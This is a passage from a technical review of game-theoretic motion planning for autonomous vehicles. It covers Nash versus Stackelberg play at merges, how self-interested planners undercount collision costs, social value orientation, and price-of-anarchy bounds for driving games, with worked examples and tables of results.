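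A pair is assessable only if the target either responded or was already changing its speed before the source did. This figure leaves out targets that did nothing, so it is not the share of drivers who respond to a first mover.

Which car counts as the source is also unclear. The results section defines it as the car that changes first, but then the target could hardly have been changing already. The method section suggests that each car takes a turn as the source. In that case, a response in one direction normally means that the target in the other direction was already changing, so the response rate could hardly exceed 50%, and all six values are below that. If this reading is right, 41% is not far from the maximum and does not show that most second movers ignore the first.

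About 64% of the detected responses came within 400 milliseconds, inside the tolerance for concurrent changes. That leaves a driver very little time to notice another car slowing down and do the same. In many cases, both drivers were probably reacting to something they could see, such as a queue ahead, or one had anticipated what the other would do.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Car-Following*, measure interaction without having to determine when a driver responded. Using highD data, they predict what a following driver will do in the next 0.6 seconds, once with information about the car in front and once without. The difference between the two predictions measures how strongly the driver is interacting with that car. It was small most of the time and rose in situations such as abrupt braking ahead. The driver may be paying attention even when the difference is small,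 because a car moving steadily gives its follower little to react to. A planner will therefore often see no response from which to learn who is following whom.

### Acting together with the order already settled

Two drivers can act at the same time and still agree on who goes first. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people merged from two lanes into one. The drivers saw both cars from above and could only speed up or slow down, and neither had right of way. Each pair did 110 runs from 11 starting situations, and the cars would have collided every time if neither driver had acted. At first the drivers could only watch, then both gained control at the same moment.

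In most runs without a collision, both drivers acted immediately. The driver who ended up in front sped up, and the other slowed down. Li and colleagues' method would probably class many of these runs as concurrent, which fits Nash play, but the drivers had evidently formed compatible ideas about who would go first before either acted. There can therefore be a leader and a follower even when the timing of visible changes doesn't show it. Li and colleagues accept this limit and say their evidence doesn't establish what drivers know, what they want or how they decide.

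The starting positions and speeds predicted the order well. In five of the 11 situations the same car always merged first, and in a sixth there was one exception. The fitted model gives the probability that the left car goes first as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-0.32 + 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v)}}$$

where $h$ is how many metres ahead the left car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster it is in metres per second. With equal speeds and a 4-metre advantage, the left car goes first 99% of the time. With no such advantage but an extra 0.8 metres per second, it goes first only 5% of the time, because the faster car approaches from further back.

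Differences between pairs of drivers mattered only in a few situations, where neither car had a clear advantage. Knowing which car has the advantage is more useful to a planner than the road layout, because the planner can measure positions and speeds before anyone reacts. When one car is clearly ahead, the Nash and Stackelberg games will often predict the same order. The choice of game matters more when the cars are nearly even, which is also when role conflict is most likely.

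The experiment left out much of real merging. The same two people also met 110 times, so they could learn each other's habits. On the road, drivers also use cues that are missing from both the simulator and the recorded trajectories. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) mentions eye contact as one way people settle who goes first at a roundabout.

Siebinga and colleagues also found that drivers held the pedal steady and changed it only when something prompted a new decision. This is a problem for both games because people who drive like this settle for a plan that is good enough and don't keep computing best responses. Siebinga and colleagues therefore advise caution in using game theory to predict how people drive.

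### Planners that change the game

Most adaptive planners adapt within a single game. Kataria and colleagues set the role by hand, and He and colleagues estimate it within a leader-follower model. In *TSC* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, each car infers at every step which neighbours it should yield to and treats them as Stackelberg leaders.

The merging planner of Zhang, Han and Grammatico, described earlier, can switch from a Nash to a Stackelberg solution. It builds a table of costs for the actions available to the ego car and the surrounding cars. The ego car can choose a gap and then stay in its lane, move over, or edge towards the line to see how the other driver reacts. The surrounding cars can assert themselves or yield. If the table has several pure Nash equilibria, the planner picks the one with the lowest social cost. If it has none, the planner uses the Stackelberg solution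 with the ego car as follower.

A payoff table has no pure equilibrium if, for example, the neighbour does better by closing the gap when the ego car moves over but by dropping back when it stays, while the ego car does better by moving over only if the neighbour drops back. Whatever the two cars do, one of them could do better by changing its action. As a follower, the ego car responds to the neighbour's choice. If the neighbour's payoff is higher for keeping the gap closed than for letting the ego car in, the ego car stays in its lane.

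Zhang, Han and Grammatico came closest to testing this flexibility when they compared their planner that allows for several equilibria with their Nash-only planner in 100 recorded merges. Neither planner collided. The planner that allows for several equilibria kept a larger time-to-collision in most scenes and steered more smoothly, with a heading acceleration of 0.12 instead of 0.14 radians per second squared in the replayed scenes, but it ended 1 to 2 centimetres further from the centre of the new lane. The gain is modest and can't be credited to the change of game alone, because the planner also prepares for different actions by the other car. They did not test the Stackelberg fallback separately.

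The controller of Zhang, Chen and colleagues switches more directly, blending a policy for strong interaction with one for weak interaction according to the measured intensity. It does not switch between Nash and Stackelberg play. In simulations of seven recorded pairs of cars, it matched the human driver's spacing more closely in most cases than a single policy fitted to randomly chosen data. Seven pairs are too few to judge how reliable this result is.

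A planner can also mix the two games in one encounter. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for games in which some cars lead others while the rest decide as equals. In simulation, a car merged into a convoy of three under four arrangements of leaders and equals. The convoy's first car accelerated and stayed in front when it was the Stackelberg leader over the merging car, but yielded and let that car go ahead when the two decided as equals. All four arrangements were safe, but the choice of game alone changed who went first. In a separate test with three small robots, the solver took about 14 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to replan while moving.

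Khan and colleagues chose the arrangement themselves in each case, so the solver does not include a way for a car to recognise which one applies. Li and colleagues count a speed change only if it lasts 400 milliseconds, and they treat the second car's change as concurrent if it starts up to 400 milliseconds after the first. A planner relying on observed timing could therefore need 0.8 seconds to tell the two patterns apart, about a quarter to a third of a typical event. Instead of waiting, an AV can try to set the order itself by moving early or visibly holding back.

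## Collisions that self-interested planners accept

Two cars that agree on who goes first can still pass too close to each other, even at a Nash equilibrium, and both might gain if both left more room. *Path Planning Games* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2019) compared equilibria with jointly optimal plans and found that self-interested agents tend to reach their goals sooner but with smaller safety margins.

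### Time against risk

Each agent in their model is a polygon that moves across a plane in discrete steps towards a goal. Random disturbances push it off course, so its position becomes less certain with every step. Agent $i$ minimises

$$J_i = \lambda T_i + (1-\lambda)\,G_i$$

where $T_i$ is the number of steps to the goal and $G_i$ stands for the risk of collision. A low $\lambda$ puts the weight on safety and a high $\lambda$ puts it on speed.

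The risk term starts from a simple bound. The chance of a collision at any point on the way can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step $t$ and each other agent $j$. The planner keeps a margin $s_{jt}$ between the two agents, scaled to the uncertainty about their positions, which gives

$$P(\text{collision}) \le \sum_{j}\sum_{t} \frac{1-\operatorname{erf}(s_{jt})}{2}$$

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as the margin grows. A margin of 0 allows a 50% chance of collision at that step, a margin of 1 about 8%, and a margin of 2 about 0.2%.

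To keep the problem easy to solve, the planner sets $G_i$ to minus the sum of the margins instead of minimising this bound, on the grounds that a larger margin always means a smaller chance of collision. This is true for a single step, but a larger sum of margins can come with a higher total risk. Margins of 1 and 1 add up to 2 and allow a total risk of 16%. Margins of 0 and 2.1 add up to 2.1 and allow 50%, yet the second plan has the better value of $G_i$. $G_i$ is therefore a rough proxy for the risk of a crash.

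### Taking turns, or planning together

To find an equilibrium, the computer picks one agent, treats the others as obstacles moving along known paths, and solves for that agent's best plan. It then does the same for another agent, using the first one's new plan, and repeats this until no plan changes. The agents have then reached a Nash equilibrium. The process is not guaranteed to converge, but it did in all of Li and Vorobeychik's experiments.

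The cooperative planner solves for all the paths at once and minimises the sum of the agents' objectives. Every agent's safety margins count in that sum.

The experiments used squares with sides of 15 units that could move up to 10 units per step in each direction. Li and Vorobeychik varied $\lambda$, but all agents in a scene had the same value.

| Scene | Paths | Safety lost at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
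| Opposing goals | Two agents, each heading for a point behind the other's start | Large |
| Parallel | Two agents side by side, 35 units apart | Large |
| Crossing, two agents | One moves up and one moves right, through the same point | Mostly at high $\lambda$ |
| Crossing, three agents | Three agents converge from different sides | Mostly at high $\lambda$ |

The total objective hardly differed between the equilibrium and cooperative solutions, but the equilibrium agents generally arrived earlier and often had much smaller safety margins. Li and Vorobeychik also ran each scene with feedback, which let agents correct their course when they drifted from their predicted positions. Feedback usually brought the equilibrium closer to the cooperative plan, except in the crossing scenes at high $\lambda$.

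They describe the outcome as more collisions than the agents would want, but their safety results are values of $G$, not counts of crashes. The direction of the effect is believable because it follows from the agents' incentives, but its size can't be converted into a crash rate. The squares also have no inertia and can move sideways at full speed without slowing down, so they resemble small drones more than cars.

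### The half of a crash that nobody counts

Self-interested planners accept collisions because each one counts the harm that a crash would do to its own vehicle and ignores the harm to the other. Economists call harm that one party's choice does to another an externality.

Suppose that a car loses 4 units in time by slowing down, that this cuts the chance of a crash with another car by 5 percentage points, and that each car would lose 50 units in a crash. Slowing down reduces the car's own expected crash loss by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than 4, so it keeps its speed. But slowing down would also reduce the other car's expected loss by 2.5, and the total reduction of 5 is more than the 4 lost in time. If both cars slowed down and the two reductions in crash risk added up, each would lose 4 in time and reduce its expected crash loss by 5.

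With a 20% chance of a crash when neither slows down, the expected costs are as follows, with A's cost first:

| | B keeps its speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its speed** | (10, 10) | (7.5, 11.5) |
| **A slows down** | (11.5, 7.5) | (9, 9) |

Each car's cost is 1.5 lower if it keeps its speed, whatever the other car does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (10, 10), although both cars would have lower costs at (9, 9). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making one car the leader doesn't help, because if the leader slowed down, the follower would still keep its speed, and only the follower's cost would fall. The Stackelberg solution is therefore also (10, 10).

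The total cost at equilibrium is 20 instead of 18, an increase of 11%, while the chance of a crash is 20% instead of 10%. The four scenes show the same pattern, with similar total costs but substantially different safety margins. Looking only at total cost can therefore make self-interested driving seem nearly harmless even when it doubles the number of crashes.

The example also helps explain an inconsistency in the paper. Li and Vorobeychik write in their introduction that the safety gap opens as agents care more about safety, but in their results the gap at crossings tends to be larger at high $\lambda$, where safety matters less. In the example, a self-interested car slows down only if its penalty for a crash exceeds 80, while a cooperating pair slows down if the penalty for each car exceeds 40. The two plans therefore differ only between 40 and 80, so increasing the weight on safety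 can first open the gap and then close it.

### The same omission in a potential game

A planner that minimises a potential appears to take everybody's costs into account, since it searches for one joint plan. It nevertheless reproduces the self-interested outcome. Write $K_{ij}$ for the collision cost that cars $i$ and $j$ each bear. The potential $\Phi$ and the social cost $C$ are then

$$\Phi = \sum_i J_i^{\text{per}} + \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}, \qquad C = \sum_i J_i^{\text{per}} + 2\sum_{i<j} K_{ij}$$

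Since the potential counts each pair's collision cost only once, minimising it gives collisions half their social weight. In the example, this is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Cars that slow down | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 20 |
| One | 11.5 | 19 |
| Both | 13 | 18 |

The argument also applies to the potential games of Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues and to the Nash controller of Kataria and colleagues. In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the factor of one half for vehicles that plan over time under random disturbances. They also prove that the total cost is at most twice the optimum when interactions are symmetric.

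A designer who controls all the cars' planners can correct this by doubling the collision penalty in every car's cost. The potential then equals the original social cost, and a planner that minimises it will slow both cars down. It is harder to tell whether a given controller needs this correction, because the penalty in a working controller is tuned rather than estimated from injuries and repairs. A designer who tuned it until the gaps looked safe may already have made up for the missing half.

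The factor of one half also assumes that a crash harms both vehicles equally. Suppose the crash penalty is 90 for a car and 10 for a lorry. An ordinary potential with the average penalty of 50 no longer matches either vehicle's incentives, so its minimum need not be an equilibrium. Hu, Wang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each vehicle's whole cost function by its own factor. With a factor of 1 for the car and 9 for the lorry, both have a collision term of 90, and minimising the new potential gives an exact equilibrium. But the lorry, which does most of the damage, still considers only its own penalty in that equilibrium, so it has less reason than the car to prevent a crash. It would accept a delay worth at most 0.5 to cut the chance of a crash by 5 percentage points, although the cut is worth 5 to the two vehicles together.

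### Counting the other driver's costs

The obvious remedy is to make each car count the other's costs as well as its own. Social value orientation (SVO), a measure that psychologists developed to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others, expresses this as the angle $\varphi$ introduced earlier. For a car whose collision cost is the same as the other car's, the angle has a simple effect. The car minimises $\cos\varphi\,J_i + \sin\varphi\,J_j$. Dividing by $\cos\varphi$ and dropping the other car's personal cost, which it can't change, leaves

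$$J_i^{\text{per}} + (1+\tan\varphi)\,K_{ij}$$

When $\varphi$ is 0 degrees, the collision cost has its selfish weight, and at 45 degrees it has double that, its full social weight. In the example, a car slows down once $\varphi$ exceeds about 31 degrees. If only A's angle is above that threshold, A's expected cost rises from 10 to 11.5 while B's falls from 10 to 7.5, so a buyer who cares only about their own trip would choose the selfish car.

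Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought SVO into driving, mainly to predict human drivers. They cite psychological studies in which about 50% of people are prosocial (an SVO angle close to 45 degrees) and about 40% are individualistic (close to 0), so a model of purely selfish drivers should be wrong about many of them. Their planner predicts the other car's path for a range of SVO angles, compares each prediction with what the car does, and favours the angles that fit best. It then solves a Nash game with the estimated angle.

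They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges from the American freeway US-101. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to a baseline in which each car treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes:

| Prediction model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Nash game, selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Nash game, best constant angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
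| Nash game, angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

Game theory without SVO reduced the squared prediction error by only 5%. Adding SVO brought the reduction to 25%, the paper's headline figure, which means the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%. These figures don't measure how many crashes a prosocial AV would avoid.

The recordings also give reason to doubt that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, the driver in the target lane first appeared selfish, then more prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again after the merge. A person's character presumably doesn't change that quickly, so the angle may partly describe the manoeuvre. In that case, it is useful for predicting the next second or two but not much use for predicting how the driver will behave at the next junction. Schwarting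 and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, which fits this reading, since the same people merge at some times and not at others.

In their simulations, an AV turned left across oncoming traffic after two selfish cars had passed and an altruistic one slowed down for it. In a merge, the AV's estimate of the angle describing another car's attitude approached the true value of 80 degrees only while the two cars were interacting, because the other car's movements revealed little about its attitude before and after that.

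### What happened when planners adopted it

SVO can fail to change a planner's behaviour at all. Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues prove this in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles* for two cars whose costs contain no proximity term and which avoid collisions only because a constraint forbids them. When one car computes its best response, the other car's path is fixed, and so is the other car's reward. That reward adds the same constant to every option, so the SVO angle does not affect the choice, and a selfish driver and an altruistic one drive identically. The formula above gives the same result, because the angle acts only through $K_{ij}$.

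Their solution is to let each driver imagine, during the first rounds of the calculation, that it also controls up to two vehicles behind it. A driver can then discover that moving over would let an ambulance through. In the final round each driver plans only for itself. Buckman and colleagues simulated an autonomous ambulance among 30 human drivers in dense two-lane traffic, with ten starting arrangements for each angle, and measured how far it travelled in 38 seconds:

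| Drivers' angle towards the ambulance | Mean distance (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 473 | 27.4 |
| 30° | 501 | 12.6 |
| 45° | 506 | 0.2 |
| 90° | 505 | 3.5 |

The ambulance travelled 7% further among drivers at 45 degrees than among selfish drivers. The paper reports 8%, based on medians. Most of the gain came with the first 30 degrees. Among selfish drivers, the ambulance sometimes got stuck behind two cars side by side, which also explains the wide spread in the first row. In a separate light-traffic test, the drivers' angle made no difference to the distance. However, the ambulance was given every driver's angle, and Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate can leave the vehicles playing different games, with no guarantee of safety.

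In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated an AV in 683 traffic scenes. The AV minimised its own risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two, each combined with the AV's travel efficiency. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision, which may differ between the two parties, as it does for a car and a cyclist.

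The planner that used the average reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the selfish planner, and raised the AV's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The ranges cover three assumed levels of uncertainty about what the AV would do next. The planner that counted only the others' risk had the worst overall result because it put the AV in much greater danger. This agrees with the formula, in which a crash gets its social weight at 45 degrees and too much weight at larger angles.

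These are the most direct figures on the harm that a self-interested planner ignores, but they don't come from a game. In the T-junction scenes, which make up 547 of the 683, the other road users follow recorded or scripted paths whatever the AV does. So the test can't show whether drivers would take advantage of a considerate AV by pushing ahead of it, as B does in the example when only A slows down.

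When both players adapt, adding concern for others can make a game less stable. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) studies two-player games with quadratic costs. If each player chooses a single action, their best responses form two straight lines that cross at the equilibrium. Changing the players' social value orientation angles, which set how much weight each player gives to the other's costs, tilts the lines. As the angles approach certain values, the lines become nearly parallel and the equilibrium moves toward infinity, even though both players are trying to help each other.

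Calderone and Oishi found this in a simulated encounter between two agents whose paths cross. When both angles were 22.5 degrees, the agents moved almost as they did at the ordinary equilibrium. The solution broke down when both angles were near 38 degrees and again near 57, on either side of the 45 degrees that a designer would probably aim for. Their proximity term rewards distance without limit, which makes extreme paths more attractive than they would be to a real planner, but they found the same breakdown in small games without that feature. A car's limits on speed and steering would keep its actions finite, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent a small change in an estimated angle from producing a very different plan.

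Researchers also disagree about whether one angle can describe a driver. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating traffic scenes, separates concern for oneself from concern for others, because a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about either, from a selfish one. When two cars cross paths, these drivers call for different responses, since a selfish driver will brake to save their own car and a reckless one may not. Because human altruism varies widely, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes relying on the AVs, whose preferences a designer can set, to steer mixed traffic towards better outcomes at a highway merge.

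*SocialDriveGen* also objects that a driver can't see another driver's goals, and so can realistically care only about things like the other's safety and comfort. This doesn't limit crash prevention much, because A can count the missing 2.5 in the example by estimating how badly a collision would hurt B, without knowing where B is going.

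## How much worse than the best outcome an equilibrium can be

At the unmarked crossing, the worse of the two pure equilibria cost 8/3 times as much as the social optimum, but that ratio depends on the costs invented for the example. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi and colleagues look for an upper limit on this ratio, called the price of anarchy, that holds for a whole class of driving games. Finding the most efficient equilibrium often takes too much computing, and the limit would show how much the cars could lose by accepting whichever one they find. If the limit is low, each AV can minimise its own cost without estimating how cooperative the others are, and nobody has to coordinate them.

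### Turning a road into a congestion game

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of shared resources. Each resource carries a penalty that depends on how many players use it, and a player's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the resources it chose. The standard example is choosing a route to work, where the resources are roads and the penalty is delay.

Zanardi and colleagues use the same idea on a much smaller scale. They divide the road into a grid of cells and time into steps, and treat each cell at each time step as a resource. A car's path is a list of the cells it covers at each step. Two cars raise each other's costs only if they occupy the same cell at the same step.

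This version penalises only collisions, so it treats passing another car at 10 centimetres the same as passing it at 10 metres. An extended version represents distance by adding copies of the grid, called proximity levels. On the lowest level, a car covers only the cells it occupies. On each higher level, it covers a larger disc, so two cars can share cells there while they are still apart on the road.

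In one example, the cells are half a metre wide and the discs have radii of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres. Two cars whose centres are 10 metres apart share cells only on the top level, where discs overlap at distances below 12 metres. At 5 metres they also share cells on the middle level, and below 3 metres they share cells on all three. Each level has its own weight, and weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.02 make the cost fall more steeply with distance than equal weights do.

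The price of a cell is a polynomial in the number of cars $l$ that use it, with no negative coefficients. Its degree $d$ sets how strongly a car reacts to the number of cars nearby. If the price is $a\,l$, then $d = 1$ and every extra car adds the same amount. If it is $a\,l^2$, then $d = 2$, and the second car adds $3a$ and the third $5a$. Most driving games add up a penalty for each neighbour, which corresponds to $d = 1$, and Zanardi and colleagues expect $d$ to be small in practice.

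The bound also depends on the ratio of personal to proximity cost. They define $\alpha^*$ as the largest number for which

$$J_i^{\text{per}} \ge \alpha^*\, J_i^{\text{cg}}$$

holds for every car, in every equilibrium and every social optimum. Here $J_i^{\text{cg}}$ is the congestion cost, which takes the place of the proximity cost. If personal costs are never below 6 and congestion costs never above 3, $\alpha^*$ is at least 2. It is a cautious measure, because a single car with a low personal cost in a single equilibrium is enough to pull it down.

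### The bound

The theorem states that the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{(k+1)^{2d+1} - k^{d+1}(k+2)^d + \alpha^*\big((k+1)^{d+1} - k^{d+1}\big)}{(1+\alpha^*)\big((k+1)^{d+1} - k^{d+1}\big) - (k+2)^d + (k+1)^d}$$

where $k$ is the positive solution of $(1+\alpha^*)\,x^{d+1} = (x+1)^d + \alpha^*$, rounded down. For $d = 1$, $k$ is always 1 and the expression shrinks to

$$\frac{5 + 3\alpha^*}{2 + 3\alpha^*}$$

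The formula gives these values:

| Degree | $\alpha^* = 0$ | $\alpha^* = 1$ | $\alpha^* = 5$ | $\alpha^* = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| $d = 2$ | 9.58 | 3.33 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| $d = 3$ | 41.54 | 10.55 | 2.48 | 1.72 |

The values for $\alpha^* = 0$ come from an older theorem about congestion games in general, but the improvement with $\alpha^*$ is new. The bound tends to 1 as personal costs dominate, because cars whose costs depend only on their own paths have nothing to compete for.

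For $d = 1$, this result holds for any number of cars, any road layout and any starting positions, and it covers the worst equilibrium as well as the best. The cars don't need to communicate, and their objectives don't need to include other cars' outcomes.

### Why it holds

The proof uses a property called smoothness. For $d = 1$ it is short, and Kesselheim (2020), in *Price of Anarchy*, gives the version without personal costs. Let $\gamma$ be an equilibrium and $\gamma^*$ the social optimum. Suppose one car leaves its equilibrium path for its path in the optimum while the others stay where they are. It can't gain by this, or $\gamma$ would not be an equilibrium. Adding up over all cars gives

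$$C(\gamma) \le \sum_i J_i(\gamma_i^*, \gamma_{-i})$$

where $\gamma_{-i}$ stands for the equilibrium paths of all the other cars.

Now take one cell that $x$ cars use in the equilibrium and $y$ cars use in the optimum. Each of the $y$ cars would find at most $x+1$ cars there, including itself, so together they would pay at most $a\,y(x+1)$. For whole numbers,

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x^2$$

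and $a\,y^2$ and $a\,x^2$ are what all the cars together pay for the cell in the optimum and in the equilibrium. Write $G$ for the total congestion cost and $P$ for the total personal cost. Summing over all cells gives

$$G(\gamma) + P(\gamma) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,G(\gamma^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,G(\gamma) + P(\gamma^*)$$

The personal costs enter the inequality unchanged because they depend only on a car's own path. Without them, the inequality reduces to $\tfrac{2}{3}G(\gamma) \le \tfrac{5}{3}G(\gamma^*)$, which gives the bound of 2.5. With them, the worst case that the definition of $\alpha^*$ allows is $P = \alpha^* G$ on both sides. The ratio is then at most $(\tfrac{5}{3}+\alpha^*)/(\tfrac{2}{3}+\alpha^*)$, the same as the formula above. For higher degrees, Zanardi and colleagues replace 5/3 and 1/3 by searching for the pair of constants that gives the lowest bound.

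Kesselheim also describes a game that reaches a ratio of exactly 2.5. Four travellers on a small network each have a direct road and a detour. Their total cost is 4 if all take the direct road and 10 if all take the detour, yet none of them can improve on the detour by switching alone. Zanardi and colleagues leave open whether cars on a real road can reach such an equilibrium.

### Paying for an empty road

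The proof relies on a car incurring a congestion cost for each cell it occupies even when it is alone, which most driving planners don't include. If each car in a cell with $l$ cars incurs a cost of $a\,l$, a lone car's cost is $a$, and a second car raises it to $2a$. Sharing every cell with one other car for the whole journey therefore only doubles a car's congestion cost, so a crash with that car can't add more than the congestion cost of driving on an empty road.

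With the usual proximity cost, which is zero when the cars are far apart, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Suppose that giving way at a crossing costs A 1 and B 90, and that a crash costs each of them 100. In one equilibrium B gives way, for a total cost of 90. The total would be 1 if A gave way, so the price of anarchy is 90. Writing this as a congestion game with $d = 1$ requires adding a fixed cost of at least 100 for each car, whatever it does. Adding 100 leaves the cars' behavior unchanged, but the two totals become 290 and 201, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.44.

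The price of anarchy has this weakness in general. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an access road that every traveller has to use. Its cost doesn't affect anyone's decision, but the longer the road is, the closer the ratio comes to 1. The paper proposes comparing travellers' savings instead, measured from the cost at which they would give up the trip. This removes the effect of a fixed cost, but it requires choosing a give-up cost for a driver at a junction.

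The fixed charge also affects how to read the table. For $d = 1$, an $\alpha^*$ of 1 means that every car's personal cost is at least as high as the extra cost of driving the whole way on top of another car. A planner that treats a crash as far worse than a delay of a few seconds will have an $\alpha^*$ close to 0, so its bound is about 2.5 rather than near 1. That bound applies to the total cost, including the fixed charge, so the part that comes from delays and close passes can differ from the best outcome by a much larger factor.

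### Cars that learned separately and together

The experiments in the same paper avoid this problem because their proximity penalty is zero beyond a safety distance. Zanardi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars at an intersection and in a merge. A car could stay in its lane, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. It received penalties for every time step, hard acceleration and closeness to others, one-time penalties for crashing or leaving the road, and a reward for arriving.

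The cars learned in two ways. In separate training, each car learned its own policy from its own reward, and the result represents a Nash equilibrium. In joint training, a single policy received every car's observations and controlled all the cars, and the result represents the social optimum. The training was repeated to find different equilibria, and the social cost of the worst equilibrium was then divided by that of the best outcome found. Each cost is an average over 200 runs because the policies are partly random.

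| Scene | Cars | Policies found | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 2 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Intersection | 3 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Intersection | 4 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Merging | 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Merging | 3 | 10 | 1.16 |
| Merging | 4 | 7 | 1.27 |

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that joint training brings only marginal improvements. A 41% loss is more than marginal, but it comes from the worst of ten policies, and in four of the six settings the loss was below 28%. The separately trained cars achieved this without communicating and with far less computation. A joint policy for four cars with four actions each has to learn to choose among 256 joint actions. These results are the strongest evidence that self-interested driving can be nearly efficient.

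The true price of anarchy is probably higher than the estimate, because errors in both the numerator and the denominator lower the ratio. Five to ten policies are unlikely to include the worst equilibrium, so the numerator is too low. Joint training can also stop short of the real optimum, which makes the denominator too high. Both errors should grow with the number of cars, which may explain why the intersection ratio falls from 1.28 to 1.18 as cars are added, although the number of policies falls too. The estimate could instead be too high if a separately trained policy had not quite reached an equilibrium and was worse than any real one.

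The ratios also measure only total cost. In Li and Vorobeychik's path-planning scenes, self-interested agents had nearly the same total cost as cooperating ones but much smaller safety margins. The learned policies could differ in a similar way without the ratios showing it.

The theorem assumes that each car commits to a whole path at the start, whereas in the experiments each car follows a policy that chooses a new action at every step, depending on where the others are. The proof doesn't carry over to such policies, because it holds the other cars' paths fixed while one car switches. If the others react, the switching car may push them into new cells, and the count of at most $x+1$ cars no longer holds. Games with reactive policies can also have equilibria that don't exist when paths are fixed in advance, for instance one in which a car gives way only because it expects the other to push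 ahead if it doesn't. Zanardi and colleagues leave a bound for reactive policies to later work.

A ratio based on the worst equilibrium may overstate the inefficiency if the cars rarely end up there. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. In one example, 73.64% of starting points lead to the optimum and 26.36% lead to an equilibrium that costs twice as much, so the price of anarchy is 2 but the weighted average is 1.26. This average is just as sensitive to fixed charges as the price of anarchy, and it grows without limit as subtracting a constant brings the optimal cost toward zero.

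### Whether the cars reach the same equilibrium

Every figure so far is for cars that all play the same equilibrium. Zanardi and colleagues found that each training run produced its own "driving culture", with its own order for crossing the intersection. Cars trained together followed the same order, but two cars from different cultures could both expect to go first or both wait for the other.

*ALGAMES* shows that when cars are as close as a collision rule allows, the equilibria can form a continuous range rather than just a choice between two orders. Suppose two cars side by side must stay 2 metres apart, and each tries to minimise its squared distance from the centre of the road. Neither can move closer to the centre without breaking the rule, so every way of dividing the 2 metres between them is an equilibrium. The squared distances add up to 2 if the cars split the gap evenly and 4 if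 one car takes the centre. The solver in *ALGAMES* narrows the range by penalising both cars equally for breaking the rule.

Replanning can lead the cars to the same equilibrium, but does not always. In a test in *ALGAMES*, two cars in a ramp merge each ran the solver independently, starting from deliberately different guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, their first plans belonged to different equilibria. The number of mismatched runs soon fell to 2, in some cases because one of the equilibria became physically impossible. In those 2, each car kept to its own solution.

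Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) had much worse results in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*. When their simulated cars followed paths from different equilibria, most test cases ended in a collision. Almost all scenes still had a collision when each car replanned at every step. The paper gives no counts, but two differences from the *ALGAMES* test probably explain much of the contrast. Its steps last a full second, whereas the solver in *ALGAMES* can update a three-car merge almost 70 times a second. Its cars also chose the equilibrium that was best for themselves every time, so they disagreed again with each new plan, while the cars in *ALGAMES* differed only in their starting guesses.

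### Choosing by social cost

A natural rule is to pick the equilibrium with the lowest social cost. If the cars know one another's cost functions and no two equilibria tie, they all pick the same equilibrium, and it is the best that self-interested cars can sustain. The convention of Liniger and Lygeros, which favours the car in front, also produces agreement but may select an equilibrium with a high social cost.

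Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, tested the rule of choosing a Nash equilibrium by social cost in a merging planner. The planner treats the surrounding cars as one player and has the Stackelberg fallback described earlier. In preliminary simulations with 500 random starts for each setting, they never needed the fallback. The chosen equilibrium always matched one of the two Stackelberg solutions, sometimes with the merging car as leader and sometimes as follower, so choosing by social cost also determined whether the merging car led.

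They then ran 200 merges per setting in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared their planner with one that always leads and with EPSILON, an earlier planner that picks the lowest-cost trajectory by hand-written criteria:

| Traffic speed | Planner | Collisions | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 m/s | Nash, lowest social cost | 1% | 8.75 |
| About 5 m/s | Stackelberg leader | 6% | 8.17 |
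| About 5 m/s | EPSILON | 2% | 8.28 |
| About 10 m/s | Nash, lowest social cost | 5% | 6.92 |
| About 10 m/s | Stackelberg leader | 11% | 6.90 |
| About 10 m/s | EPSILON | 30% | 6.78 |

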